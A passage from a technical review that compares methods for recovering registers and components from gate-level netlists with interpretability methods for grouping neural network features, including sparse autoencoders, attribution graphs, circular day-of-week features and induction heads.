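| RSA encryption | 295 | 0.90 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.63 |

The simplest method has the best score in the table, on the RSA circuit, and also the worst, on the AES circuit. Meade and colleagues suggest that the RSA circuit is too small and simple to contain much repetition, which would lower the scores of the other three methods. The AES circuit has plenty of repetition, but control signals probably don't distinguish its registers. In another AES design with the same number of flip-flops, all the flip-flops share one clock and one set of control signals.

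REBUS does best on the other three netlists, though it has the advantage of being given the input words. REPCA needs an estimate of how many words there are, and its scores drop when the estimate is too low. REWIND's results depend heavily on how many gates back it searches. Increasing this from two to six raised its average score on the MSP430 from 0.41 to 0.69, but on the AES circuit, searching back five gates took over an hour on average, compared with 15 seconds for REBUS.

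Language models can learn what similar logic looks like, instead of relying on a score defined by hand. ReBERT, from the chip design group WISCAD at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses BERT, a language model that reads a whole sequence of symbols at once. A circuit isn't a sequence, so writing out a fan-in cone as a row of gate names loses the information about which gate feeds which. According to WISCAD's *Best Paper Candidate* (2024), ReBERT combines three encodings of the circuit, one of which records each gate's position in the branching structure.

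Karadağ and colleagues class ReBERT with the methods that compare the logic around each bit. It therefore relies on that logic repeating from bit to bit and, like those methods, would have difficulty grouping bits whose logic synthesis has made different, unless its training included similar cases. *RTLREX* (2026), which aims to recover complete RTL, also points out that ReBERT's groupings reveal the operands but don't reconstruct the function the circuit computes from them.

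### Flip-flops and their neighbours

*DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) takes almost the opposite approach. The DANA program discards the gates and keeps only the flip-flops. It draws an arrow from one flip-flop to another wherever a signal can travel from the first to the second through ordinary logic. The flip-flop at the arrow's tail is called the predecessor, and the one at its head is called the successor.

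Each flip-flop starts in its own group. DANA then applies nine operations, called passes, that merge or split groups. Some passes merge groups that have the same predecessor or successor groups, others merge groups that have equal numbers of predecessors or successors, and one merges groups that share clock and control signals. The splitting passes break up groups whose members have different neighbours. DANA merges flip-flops only if they share clock and control signals and belong to the same estimated stage, meaning the same step in the flow of data through the chip.

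The register `total` shows why one pass is not enough. Suppose a and b come from two 4-bit registers, and `load` works by stopping the clock to `total`, so no flip-flop needs to feed back its old value. The lowest bit of `total` then has two predecessors and the top bit has eight. A pass that looks for identical predecessors finds nothing to merge. But once another pass has grouped the flip-flops of a and those of b separately, all four bits of `total` have the same two predecessor groups, and the next round can merge them.

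DANA runs every combination of two passes, which produces many groupings, and combines them by voting. It counts how many groupings contain each group. From the groups within 10% of the highest count, it chooses the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. It then removes the candidates that conflict with this choice and repeats the selection until none are left. The result is the starting point for the next round, and DANA stops when a round repeats an earlier grouping.

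Albartus and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call "magic" values, settings like REWIND's threshold that an analyst facing an unknown chip has no good way to choose. DANA's user doesn't have to set any, but two are still built in, the 10% and the eight. The preference for larger groups suits data registers but works against a 4-bit register like `total` and the small registers that often hold control states.

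DANA was tested on nine open-source designs, each synthesized both for an ordinary chip and for an FPGA. An analyst who knows the likely register sizes, for example from a data sheet, can tell DANA to favour them, so the table includes scores with and without that help. Purity measures how well the recovered groups keep bits from different registers apart.

| Design | Flip-flops (chip) | NMI (chip) | Purity (chip) | NMI with sizes (chip) | NMI (FPGA) |
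|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 6,720 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DES encryption | 1,976 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| PRESENT encryption | 151 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| RSA encryption | 8,715 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| SHA-3 hashing | 2,245 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| edge, 32-bit processor | 2,929 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ibex, 32-bit processor | 2,354 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
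| open8, 8-bit processor | 208 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OpenTitan security chip | 22,134 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

DES has the lowest purity because grouping by shared neighbours can't always separate registers that work together. In each of its 16 rounds, a 56-bit key and two 32-bit halves of the message move forward together, and DANA merged them into one 120-bit register. It separated them when given the expected sizes. In SHA-3, DANA instead split one long register into a chain of pieces of about 32 bits. Albartus and colleagues argue that an analyst could still make sense of both results, since all 16 DES rounds were visible and the SHA-3 pieces were obviously connected. The reference groupings are also only approximate, because they come from the names engineers gave to registers.

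They support the point with OpenTitan. Knowing only which encryption functions the chip offers, they looked for registers of suitable sizes and checked which ones fed which. One 256-bit register fed itself and a 128-bit register but received nothing back, as expected of an AES key register, and the chip's documentation confirmed that it was one. In a separate search for the processor's program counter, setting DANA to favour 31-bit registers reduced the candidates from roughly 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers.

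Albartus and colleagues also tried merging and splitting groups by the shape of the logic between flip-flops, much the same cue that REWIND uses, but this made DANA's results worse. Repeated bitslices are still the better way to find an adder and put its bits in order, but the connections between registers seem to be a more dependable cue for deciding which flip-flops form a register.

### Gated clocks and positions on the chip

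DANA's scores on ordinary chips depend on whether synthesis used clock gating. Designers often use this technique to save power by stopping the clock from reaching a register that doesn't need to change. All the bits of such a register share a branch of the clock, which DANA can use almost as a label for the register. Without clock gating, `load` would instead control four multiplexers, which are part of the logic that DANA discards.

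In *LADA*, Xu and Pagliarini (2026) measured how much DANA's results depend on clock gating. They resynthesized DANA's nine designs with a different gate library and got an average NMI of 0.86, close to the original 0.88. With clock gating turned off, the average fell to 0.56. On 60 other designs, it fell from 0.87 to 0.53. Clock gating is common, so the higher figures are still relevant to many real chips, but an analyst can't count on them for every netlist.

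LADA, their own program, also uses the position of each flip-flop. Chip design software tends to place the flip-flops of one register close together to keep the wires short, and an analyst who has imaged a chip knows where every cell is. LADA runs DANA's passes but prevents them from merging groups that are far apart or splitting groups whose flip-flops are close together. It then checks the 16 nearest neighbours of each flip-flop to find groups that may be fragments of one register. It merges a pair of these groups if they score high enough on a weighted combination of closeness and similarity of predecessors, successors and clocks.

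This raised the average on the nine designs from 0.86 to 0.95. The biggest gain was on SHA-3, which went from 0.67 to 0.99, presumably because the fragments of its long register lay side by side. Xu and Pagliarini had chosen LADA's settings using those nine designs, so the 60 others are a fairer test. Their average rose only from 0.87 to 0.90, with 37 designs improving and 18 getting worse, mostly by a very small amount.

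Xu and Pagliarini examined a processor's layout and found two reasons why position can be a poor guide to which flip-flops form a register. Registers that feed the same logic are placed close to it, so the areas their flip-flops occupy overlap. Other registers are spread over a wide area, and output registers may be placed along the edges of the chip. Merging and splitting by distance alone led to mistakes, so LADA combines distance with DANA's cues. When clock gating was off and those cues were weak, the results became erratic. NMI rose by 0.73 on one design but fell by more than 0.80 on another, a simple data queue.

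Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information*, found position useful on FPGAs, although Albartus and colleagues had expected it to be much less reliable there because the chip's fixed layout can force a register's bits apart. Their program first groups elements that occupy the same site, a small block of the FPGA, and then joins nearby sites with similar wiring. In one comparison, the average NMI was 0.74 when the program used position in both steps, 0.63 when it used position only in the first, and 0.48 without position.

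Those results required hand-set limits on distance and on differences in wiring. Results averaged 0.73 across 13 designs with the best pair of limits, but 0.56 with a looser pair. An analyst with an unknown netlist would not know which pair to use. LADA's second stage counts nearest neighbours instead of using a fixed distance, though LADA still has more than a dozen other settings.

### Using a grouping without knowing whether it is right

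Registers can be parts of a larger structure, such as a memory made of many identical words. *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation* (Rao and Sisco, 2024) presents a method for combining registers into memories. The method found the memories in all 13 test examples and got the dimensions right in 10. Any such step depends on the earlier grouping of bits into registers, so a wrongly split or merged register can distort the recovered memory.

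Albartus and colleagues point out that an analyst working on a real chip has no score for how good a grouping is. Word propagation can at least check its guesses by simulation, which shows whether the whole word arrives. DANA and LADA have no comparable test, because their groups of flip-flops don't describe what the circuit computes, so there is nothing to prove or disprove.

The language-model agents of Efe and colleagues indirectly test the grouping, because they would struggle to write compact, word-level RTL if the bits of a word were split across different pieces of the netlist. Disguising the netlist without changing its behaviour didn't prevent recovery in their tests. A compact rewrite that passes the proof is good evidence that the grouping was useful, but it doesn't show that the original engineers grouped the bits the same way.

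## Grouping neurons into features, and how far features resemble words

A netlist analyst can group flip-flops directly, but an interpretability researcher who expects superposition has to extract a network's features first. This usually produces far more features than a person can follow, so the researcher then has to group them.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual tool for separating features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the activations of the network under study. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a training objective that amounts to this, summed over many examples:

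```
f    = ReLU(E·x)
loss = ‖x − D·f‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)
```

Training adjusts the weights in the matrices E and D. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the number of features used at once. Training can't make gradual adjustments based on a count, so in practice a smoother measure replaces it. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.

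A low loss on this objective does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, as the earlier example of two features sharing one neuron shows. The features had strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and the neuron's activation was their difference, 0.2. An SAE with weights of +1 and −1 would assign the first feature a strength of 0.2 and the second a strength of 0, which rebuilds the activation perfectly. The true strengths would also rebuild it, but they would incur twice the penalty because they use two features instead of one.

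Large language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers move information between token positions, while their MLP layers contain the neurons and work on one position at a time. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

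```
a[l] = JumpReLU(W_enc[l]·x[l])
ŷ[l] = W_dec[1→l]·a[1] + ... + W_dec[l→l]·a[l]
loss = Σ_l ‖ŷ[l] − y[l]‖² + λ · Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c · ‖w_i[l]‖ · a_i[l])
```

Here y[l] is the true output of MLP layer l, ŷ[l] is the transcoder's estimate, and w_i[l] contains all the output weights of feature i in layer l. JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold with zero. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty again behaves roughly like a count of active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

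Researchers may not always need to group neurons into features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a model choose "are" after "the parents". They replaced every neuron outside a chosen set with its average activation and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. A set of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and was as small as the best sets of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had found sets about 100 times larger because they used the outputs of MLP layers, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together.

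The result only partly supports Cammarata's view that neurons are usable as they are. A neuron in the set of 200 for grammar may also belong to sets for unrelated tasks. When Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with raw neurons, counting only strong activations, the features did better on every measure, including how well short descriptions fitted them.

### What an attribution graph covers

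Ameisen and colleagues use transcoder features to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its next token on one particular prompt. They replace the neurons with features and add a correction wherever the features don't reproduce a layer's output exactly. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Attention stays fixed at whatever it was when the original model ran. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, with one edge for each contribution:

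```
edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)
```

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Removing the parts with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state Dallas is in, and used the method to trace how the model arrived at "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To test this in the model itself, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

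Such graphs cover only part of what a model does. When features replaced the neurons in an 18-layer test model, without corrections, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. In one representative graph, 61% of the prompt's influence on the output passed through features without passing through any error node. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

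### From features to supernodes

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of features, many of them closely related. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model would output "during", and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Researchers call this feature splitting.

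Ameisen and colleagues merge related features into supernodes, usually by hand. In a prompt that calls for the acronym DAG, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They form one supernode because all three matter here only because the word starts with D. On another prompt, it might be better to keep them separate. Ameisen and colleagues also tried clustering features automatically, by their output directions or their connections in the graph, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

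Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. They instead give a language model a short description of each feature and ask it to group the features. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. They also gave a judge model a supernode's description and asked it to pick out the member from ten feature descriptions. The judge succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for human ones, but this test favours groups made from descriptions. When the judge had to recognise texts that activate the features, both kinds of group scored 82%. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

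Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, rely on how features behave. They run a few extra prompts on the same concepts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and record where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign it a role and a name. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins the Texas group, while one that peaks on whatever word comes just before "Austin" joins "Say (Austin)". For the Dallas prompt, they compared the result with a published human annotation:

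| | Human | Probe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 21 | 458 |
| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Share of influence passing through grouped features | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Other states' prompts redirected to "Austin" (of 49) | 38 | 40 |

The automatic groups have more influence, as expected, since they contain over 20 times as many features. The last row is a better test of the grouping, and the two are almost equal there. The automatic method supplied the other states' features in both cases. Random sets of features never redirected the answer, and choosing the most influential features worked for at most 6 of the 49 states.

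The method closest to netlist analysis is a program called ADAG. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron with two lists, one of how much each token in the prompt contributed to its activation and one of how much it contributed to each candidate answer. The program compares two neurons on each list, which gives an input similarity A and an output similarity C, and combines these with a harmonic mean:

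```
S = 2AC / (A + C)        (negative similarities count as 0)
```

If A is 0.9 and C is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but S is 0.18, so neurons that respond to the same words but affect the answer differently stay apart. A standard clustering method then divides the neurons into as many groups as the user chooses. With 64 groups, switching off the one labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. ADAG's groups were not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 for separation on a scale from −1 to 1.

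### Shared membership and the order of bits

Unlike a flip-flop, which normally belongs to one word, a neuron in superposition doesn't belong to any single feature. ADAG does assign each neuron to exactly one group, but the groups depend on the prompts, whereas a flip-flop belongs to the same register whatever the chip is doing.

Supernodes also differ from words in how their members combine. Each of the four bits of `total` is a digit with its own place value, so together they can represent 16 numbers, and swapping two bits can change the number. The three "digital" features have no order, and together they represent little more than the presence of one word. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. The bits of a word have no such tendency, and in a random number they are independent. In this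 respect, a supernode is more like the copies synthesis makes of a gate that drives many others than like a word.

### Circles for the days of the week

The closest counterparts to words are features that need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In one group from GPT-2, an early language model, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other groups showed the same pattern for months and for the years of the twentieth century.

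They also explain why an SAE would break up a circle. Two features are enough to describe any point on it, but both would usually have to be active at once. If the SAE instead learns many features spread around the circle, such as one per day, it can describe each point with fewer active features and a smaller penalty. The objective thus splits one variable into many pieces that the analyst must put back together, much as synthesis does to a register. The pieces are more like a one-hot register, in which seven flip-flops stand for the seven days and exactly one is on, than like binary digits.

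Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift turns it into either of two things:

- *A separable feature*, whose parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might.
- *A mixture*, part of which is inactive whenever another part is active, as with a separate signal for each breed of dog.

Ordinary hardware words would fail this test. A register holding random 32-bit numbers is separable because its bits are independent, and a one-hot register is a mixture. Analysts count both as words because the circuit uses their bits together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, so their experiments on how models use the circles are better evidence for comparing features to words.

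Those experiments used questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle, while setting everything else in that activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore seem to use the circle as a single variable, at least on these questions. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 of 49 such questions right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

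Unlike a word, which has a limited number of values, a circle has infinitely many points. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved the representation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by at most slightly more than a minute.

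Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states, which would make it more like a word. A three-bit register that stores the day uses seven of its eight possible codes. The arcs between the days may be similar to the eighth code, a possible state that the system does not use. The days of the week are an easy case for this view because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

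Nobody knows how common such features are, whereas multi-bit words are very common in netlists. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how irreducible they seemed, and the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. It was unclear whether the other high-ranking groups had no meaning or had a meaning the researchers had missed.

### Looking for the hardware cues

The main cue for finding an adder in a netlist is its repeated bitslices, which have no direct equivalent in the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit, using a feature for "6 + 9", and another that estimates the total at about 92. Together, the two paths give 95. A different feature handles "7 + 8", and both it and the "6 + 9" feature feed features for "ends in 5".

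The model needs these lookup features because of how features add up their inputs. Before the threshold, the input to a feature is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, plus perhaps a constant, so:

```
input(1,4) + input(2,3) = input(1,3) + input(2,4)
```

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes both terms on the left positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and couldn't detect a sum of 5 in one step.

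Features repeat from one layer to the next. On a prompt that asked for Copenhagen's country, transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. This simplifies the graph but may hide real steps, since the single-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other.

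Attention has its own form of shared control. Each attention layer has several heads, and a single number determines how strongly a head copies information from one token to another, much as `load` controls all four bits of `total`. But that number applies to everything the head copies, so grouping by it may put too many features together. Attribution graphs also hold attention fixed, so this cue isn't available from them. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter B but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Arora and colleagues suggest adding attention to ADAG but have not tried it.

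ADAG's two lists are a version of the shared-neighbours cue. The cue is no use in a fully connected layer, but it becomes usable on a particular prompt because most connections then contribute little. Weights alone can mislead, even between transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. A large weight between two features never affects the model's output if the features are never active together.

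A feature's layer and token position carry information, unlike the order of neurons within a layer, which is arbitrary. Birardi and Paulo use the layer in one of their rules, which allows "Say" features only in the second half of the network. Patel and colleagues use neither layer nor token position, but suggest including both in future work.

Interpretability researchers have gotten their most productive evidence so far from outside the four hardware cues, by reading the text that activates a feature and writing new prompts to test it. A netlist analyst can simulate a circuit on any input, as word propagation does, but bits on a wire don't come with a readable meaning.

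### Signals that belong to two words

Words in a netlist can overlap too, which Meade and colleagues call "multi-membership". When two words contain the same bit, synthesis may keep only one copy, or a wire may behave differently depending on control signals. Meade and colleagues list overlapping words among the main unsolved problems of dividing up a netlist, although their own programs place each signal in only one word.

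Merging identical bits is a much milder problem than superposition. The shared bit has the correct value for both words, so an analyst only needs to list it under each. A neuron in superposition holds a sum of contributions from different features, such as 0.2 from 0.8 and −0.6, which may not be the right value for either feature.

A wire that carries an address at one moment and data at the next is a better match, since it saves space by serving two purposes at different times. The chip's control logic prevents the two uses from overlapping, and an analyst who finds that logic can tell which one applies. In a neural network, two features that share a neuron can occur together, though this is unlikely.

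Extracting features from neurons has no good counterpart in word recovery, because a netlist analyst never has to separate a sum into its parts. Grouping bits into words is more like grouping features into larger features. The parallel is strongest when the group holds one of several values that the model uses as a unit, as with the days of the week, but most supernodes don't do this. If researchers can start from neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, they can skip feature extraction, but they still have to find out which groups of neurons act as variables.

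## Matching subcircuits against a library of known components

Once analysts know which signals form words, they can find out what the logic between the words does by comparing it with a library of known components, such as adders, shifters and counters. A structural match requires the same gates with the same wiring, while a functional match requires only the same outputs for every possible input.

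### Two adders with one function

The 4-bit adder from the earlier examples passes its carry up from column to column. With g[i] for a[i] AND b[i], and p[i] for a[i] XOR b[i], its upper carries are:

```
carry[2] = g[1] OR (p[1] AND g[0])
carry[3] = g[2] OR (p[2] AND carry[2])
```

This design is slow, because the top column has to wait for all the others. Synthesis can produce a faster adder by computing the last carry directly:

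```
carry[3] = g[2] OR (p[2] AND g[1]) OR (p[2] AND p[1] AND g[0])
```

Substituting the first line into the second gives the third, so the two adders have the same function. A structural search for the slow adder would still miss the fast one. The search for bitslices compares functions, but it would also miss the fast adder, because `carry[2]` is no longer in the fan-in cone of `carry[3]` and can't be part of a matching cut.

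Structural matching also takes a lot of computation. Finding a small graph inside a large one, called subgraph isomorphism, is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Karadağ and colleagues report that early researchers tried it on whole designs, and that the long running time led others to look for faster comparisons.

### Testing the logic between two words

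Subramanyan and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the functions of whole modules. Their program picks two words that could be operands and one that could be the result, then cuts out the largest piece of logic that leads from the first two to the third. Any other signals that enter the piece are side inputs, and these often select one of several operations. For example, a piece with one side input s might compute this on 4-bit numbers that wrap around at 16:

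```
result = a + (b XOR ssss) + s
```

The piece adds when s is 0, but when s is 1 it flips every bit of b and adds 1, in effect subtracting b. A plain comparison with an adder would fail because the piece behaves as an adder only when s is 0.

The program therefore looks for a setting Y of the side inputs that makes the piece equal to the reference module for all data inputs X. It joins the two circuits into a miter, which feeds both the same inputs and outputs a 1 if their results differ:

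```
∃Y ∀X : miter(X, Y) = 0
```

The formula is true if a single Y makes the miter output 0 for every X. In the example, Y is s = 0, and X covers all 256 pairs of 4-bit numbers. The order of the quantifiers matters. If Y could change with X, a piece that copied four side inputs straight to its output would pass as an adder, because those inputs could be set to the sum of each a and b.

A solver for such formulas also returns the Y it finds, so the analyst learns which control setting selects the operation. Subramanyan and colleagues used this method to identify the 8-bit arithmetic unit in the 8051 microcontroller, which the bitslice search had missed. But they had to consult the 8051's instruction set to learn which operations to test and how wide the inputs were. An analyst with an undocumented chip would have to guess. They leave building a large library of such components to future work.

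### Recognizing counters

Counters come in any width and with different reset and enable logic, so Subramanyan and colleagues test for a property that counters share instead of comparing with a reference circuit. A bit in a binary counter flips when all the lower bits are 1, as in the step from 0111 to 1000. Each flip-flop must therefore depend on itself and on all the lower bits, but on none of the higher ones. The program first searches for sets of flip-flops with these dependencies.

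An accumulator, a register that adds a number b to its own contents on every tick, has the same connections. To rule out such cases, the program takes the logic that computes each bit's next value and fixes the suspected counter bits in three ways:

- all lower bits at 1 and the bit itself at 0
- all lower bits at 1 and the bit itself at 1
- at least one lower bit at 0 and the bit itself at 1

In a counter, the function that remains in each case depends only on control signals such as reset and enable, and it is the same for every bit. A solver checks this. In the accumulator, the first case leaves b[0] for the lowest bit but b[0] XOR b[1] for the next, so the accumulator fails the check.

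The test found five counters in the 8051. When the team added a Trojan that disabled the arithmetic unit after five XOR instructions in a row, the test found a sixth counter, which counted those instructions. Subramanyan and colleagues argue that library entries for small building blocks like counters are more useful for finding Trojans than entries for whole Trojans, which can take many forms.

### Choosing between overlapping matches

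The tests run independently, so several proposed modules can contain the same gate. For example, the logic that reads a memory is a tree of multiplexers, so both the memory test and the multiplexer search will find it. On the 8051, the program proposed 5,447 decoders and kept 48. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier version that deleted any module lying entirely inside another and left the remaining conflicts to the analyst.

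The 2014 version resolves the conflicts with an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each proposed module i has a variable x_i, which is 1 if the program keeps the module and 0 if it doesn't:

```
maximize    Σ size_i · x_i
subject to  Σ x_i ≤ 1     for each gate, over the modules that contain it
```

This can be wasteful. If a 5-bit multiplexer shares two of its bits with a memory, the program has to discard one of the two modules completely. A refined version gives each bit of the multiplexer its own variable, so it can keep the memory and the other three bits. The table shows the percentage of gates covered before the program resolves overlaps, and after it does so in each way:

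| Design | Gates | With overlaps | Whole modules | Divisible modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip router | 896 | 65 | 52.5 | 64.3 |
| Voting machine | 1,360 | 53 | 41.0 | 44.9 |
| Open8 processor | 1,807 | 70 | 55.2 | 62.3 |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 64 | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| ae18 processor | 3,466 | 69 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| 16-bit MIPS processor | 6,986 | 94 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,164 | 79 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
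| Floating-point processor | 14,291 | 78 | 69.3 | 73.3 |

The three largest designs have the highest final coverage because they contain many repeated bitslices, while irregular control logic makes up a larger share of the smaller ones.

The team also analysed a commercial-scale chip with 375,090 logic elements. Many of these were buffers, delays and pairs of inverters that had no effect on the chip's logic, and removing them left 168,730. The program covered 68% of the simplified chip, although the tests for counters and shift registers ran out of time. To run those tests, the team split the chip into its seven cores by tracing each core's reset signal. Coverage of the individual cores ranged from 62% to 88%. The highest figure, for the video core, depended heavily on prior knowledge, because more than 12,000 of the core's 19,422 gates belonged to a single structure that the team found with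 a search written specially for that structure.

### Unknown input order

To compare an unknown circuit with a reference circuit, the analyst also has to match each input of one to an input of the other. The analyst may know which 32 wires form a word but not their order, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Li, Wasson and Seshia (2012), in *Reverse engineering circuits using behavioral pattern mining*, recorded the inputs and outputs of both circuits as they ran and looked for patterns that would pair up the signals.

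*Simulation Graphs for Reverse Engineering* (Soeken, Sterin and colleagues, 2015) shows that a small set of well-chosen tests is enough to find which column each input of an adder belongs to. When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, exactly one output turns on. Two inputs that turn on the same output belong to the same column. Setting both to 1 turns on the next column's output instead, which gives the order of the columns. A 32-bit adder has 64 inputs, so this takes 64 tests with one input on and 2,016 with two, compared with 2⁶⁴ possible input combinations.

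Other components need different tests and reasoning, so Soeken and colleagues use a general method. They draw a graph that links each test to the inputs it sets to 1 and the outputs that turn on, then search for the library component's graph inside the unknown block's graph. This is subgraph isomorphism again, applied to behaviour instead of wiring. If the search fails, the block does not contain the component, at least not with its inputs and outputs on the block's boundary. A match still needs an equivalence check, because the tests cover so few input combinations. The method found 32-bit arithmetic components in blocks with more than 300 inputs.

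Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues (2014), in *Template-based circuit understanding*, make the unknown order part of the formula:

```
∃order ∃Y ∀X : miter(order(X), Y) = 0
```

They also replace the fixed library with templates, because optimized designs often contain components that no library would include. One of their examples is a counter that restarts after 3,145,728 steps. In a template, the analyst writes down what is known or suspected, such as "this circuit adds under one setting and compares under another", and leaves open the settings and the order of the inputs.

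Two solvers then alternate. The first picks an input order and a setting, and the second looks for input values that make the circuit and the template give different outputs. Those values become a new constraint on the first solver and often rule out many other candidates. Signatures, which are properties that don't depend on the order of the inputs, narrow the search further. In the 4-bit adder, for example, each of the two lowest inputs can affect four sum bits, while each of the two highest can affect only one, so no correct order can swap a lowest input with a highest one.

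The best solver solved 37 of 40 test problems within an hour each. DepQBF, which Subramanyan and colleagues had used for their simpler formula, solved none. Even a fast solver needs the right piece of the netlist as input, and Karadağ and colleagues criticise some matching methods for assuming that an earlier step has divided the netlist perfectly.

### Two candidates for a library of network mechanisms

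A comparable library for neural networks would contain mechanisms that researchers have understood in one network and expect to find in others. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are an obvious candidate. If a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again, an induction head makes "Quill" more likely as the next word. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that this takes two attention heads. An earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" carries a record of "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to "Quill" because it carries that record, and copies it.

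*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) finds these heads by their behaviour. The models read a sequence of random tokens that contains the pair A B once and ends with another A. Xu selects the heads that attend to B at least 50 times as strongly as they would under uniform attention, then disables them and compares the effect with disabling other heads in the same layers. Every model tested, up to 7 billion parameters, depended on a group of three to six heads. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, which scored only 1 to 5% on these sequences before any heads were disabled.

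This procedure resembles behavioural matching in hardware, where a quick test finds a candidate and a stricter one confirms it. The quick test alone can mislead. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a search for the training examples that promote induction heads. The search worked less well when it measured only where a head attends and not what it copies.

Researchers can also find induction heads without looking for them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a general survey of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that ranked the strongest induction head third and three more in the top 15. On ordinary text, the same head was among the least active by a similar measure, ranking 203rd. An analyst who never supplied the right conditions would miss it, as with the subtractor in the 8051's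 arithmetic unit.

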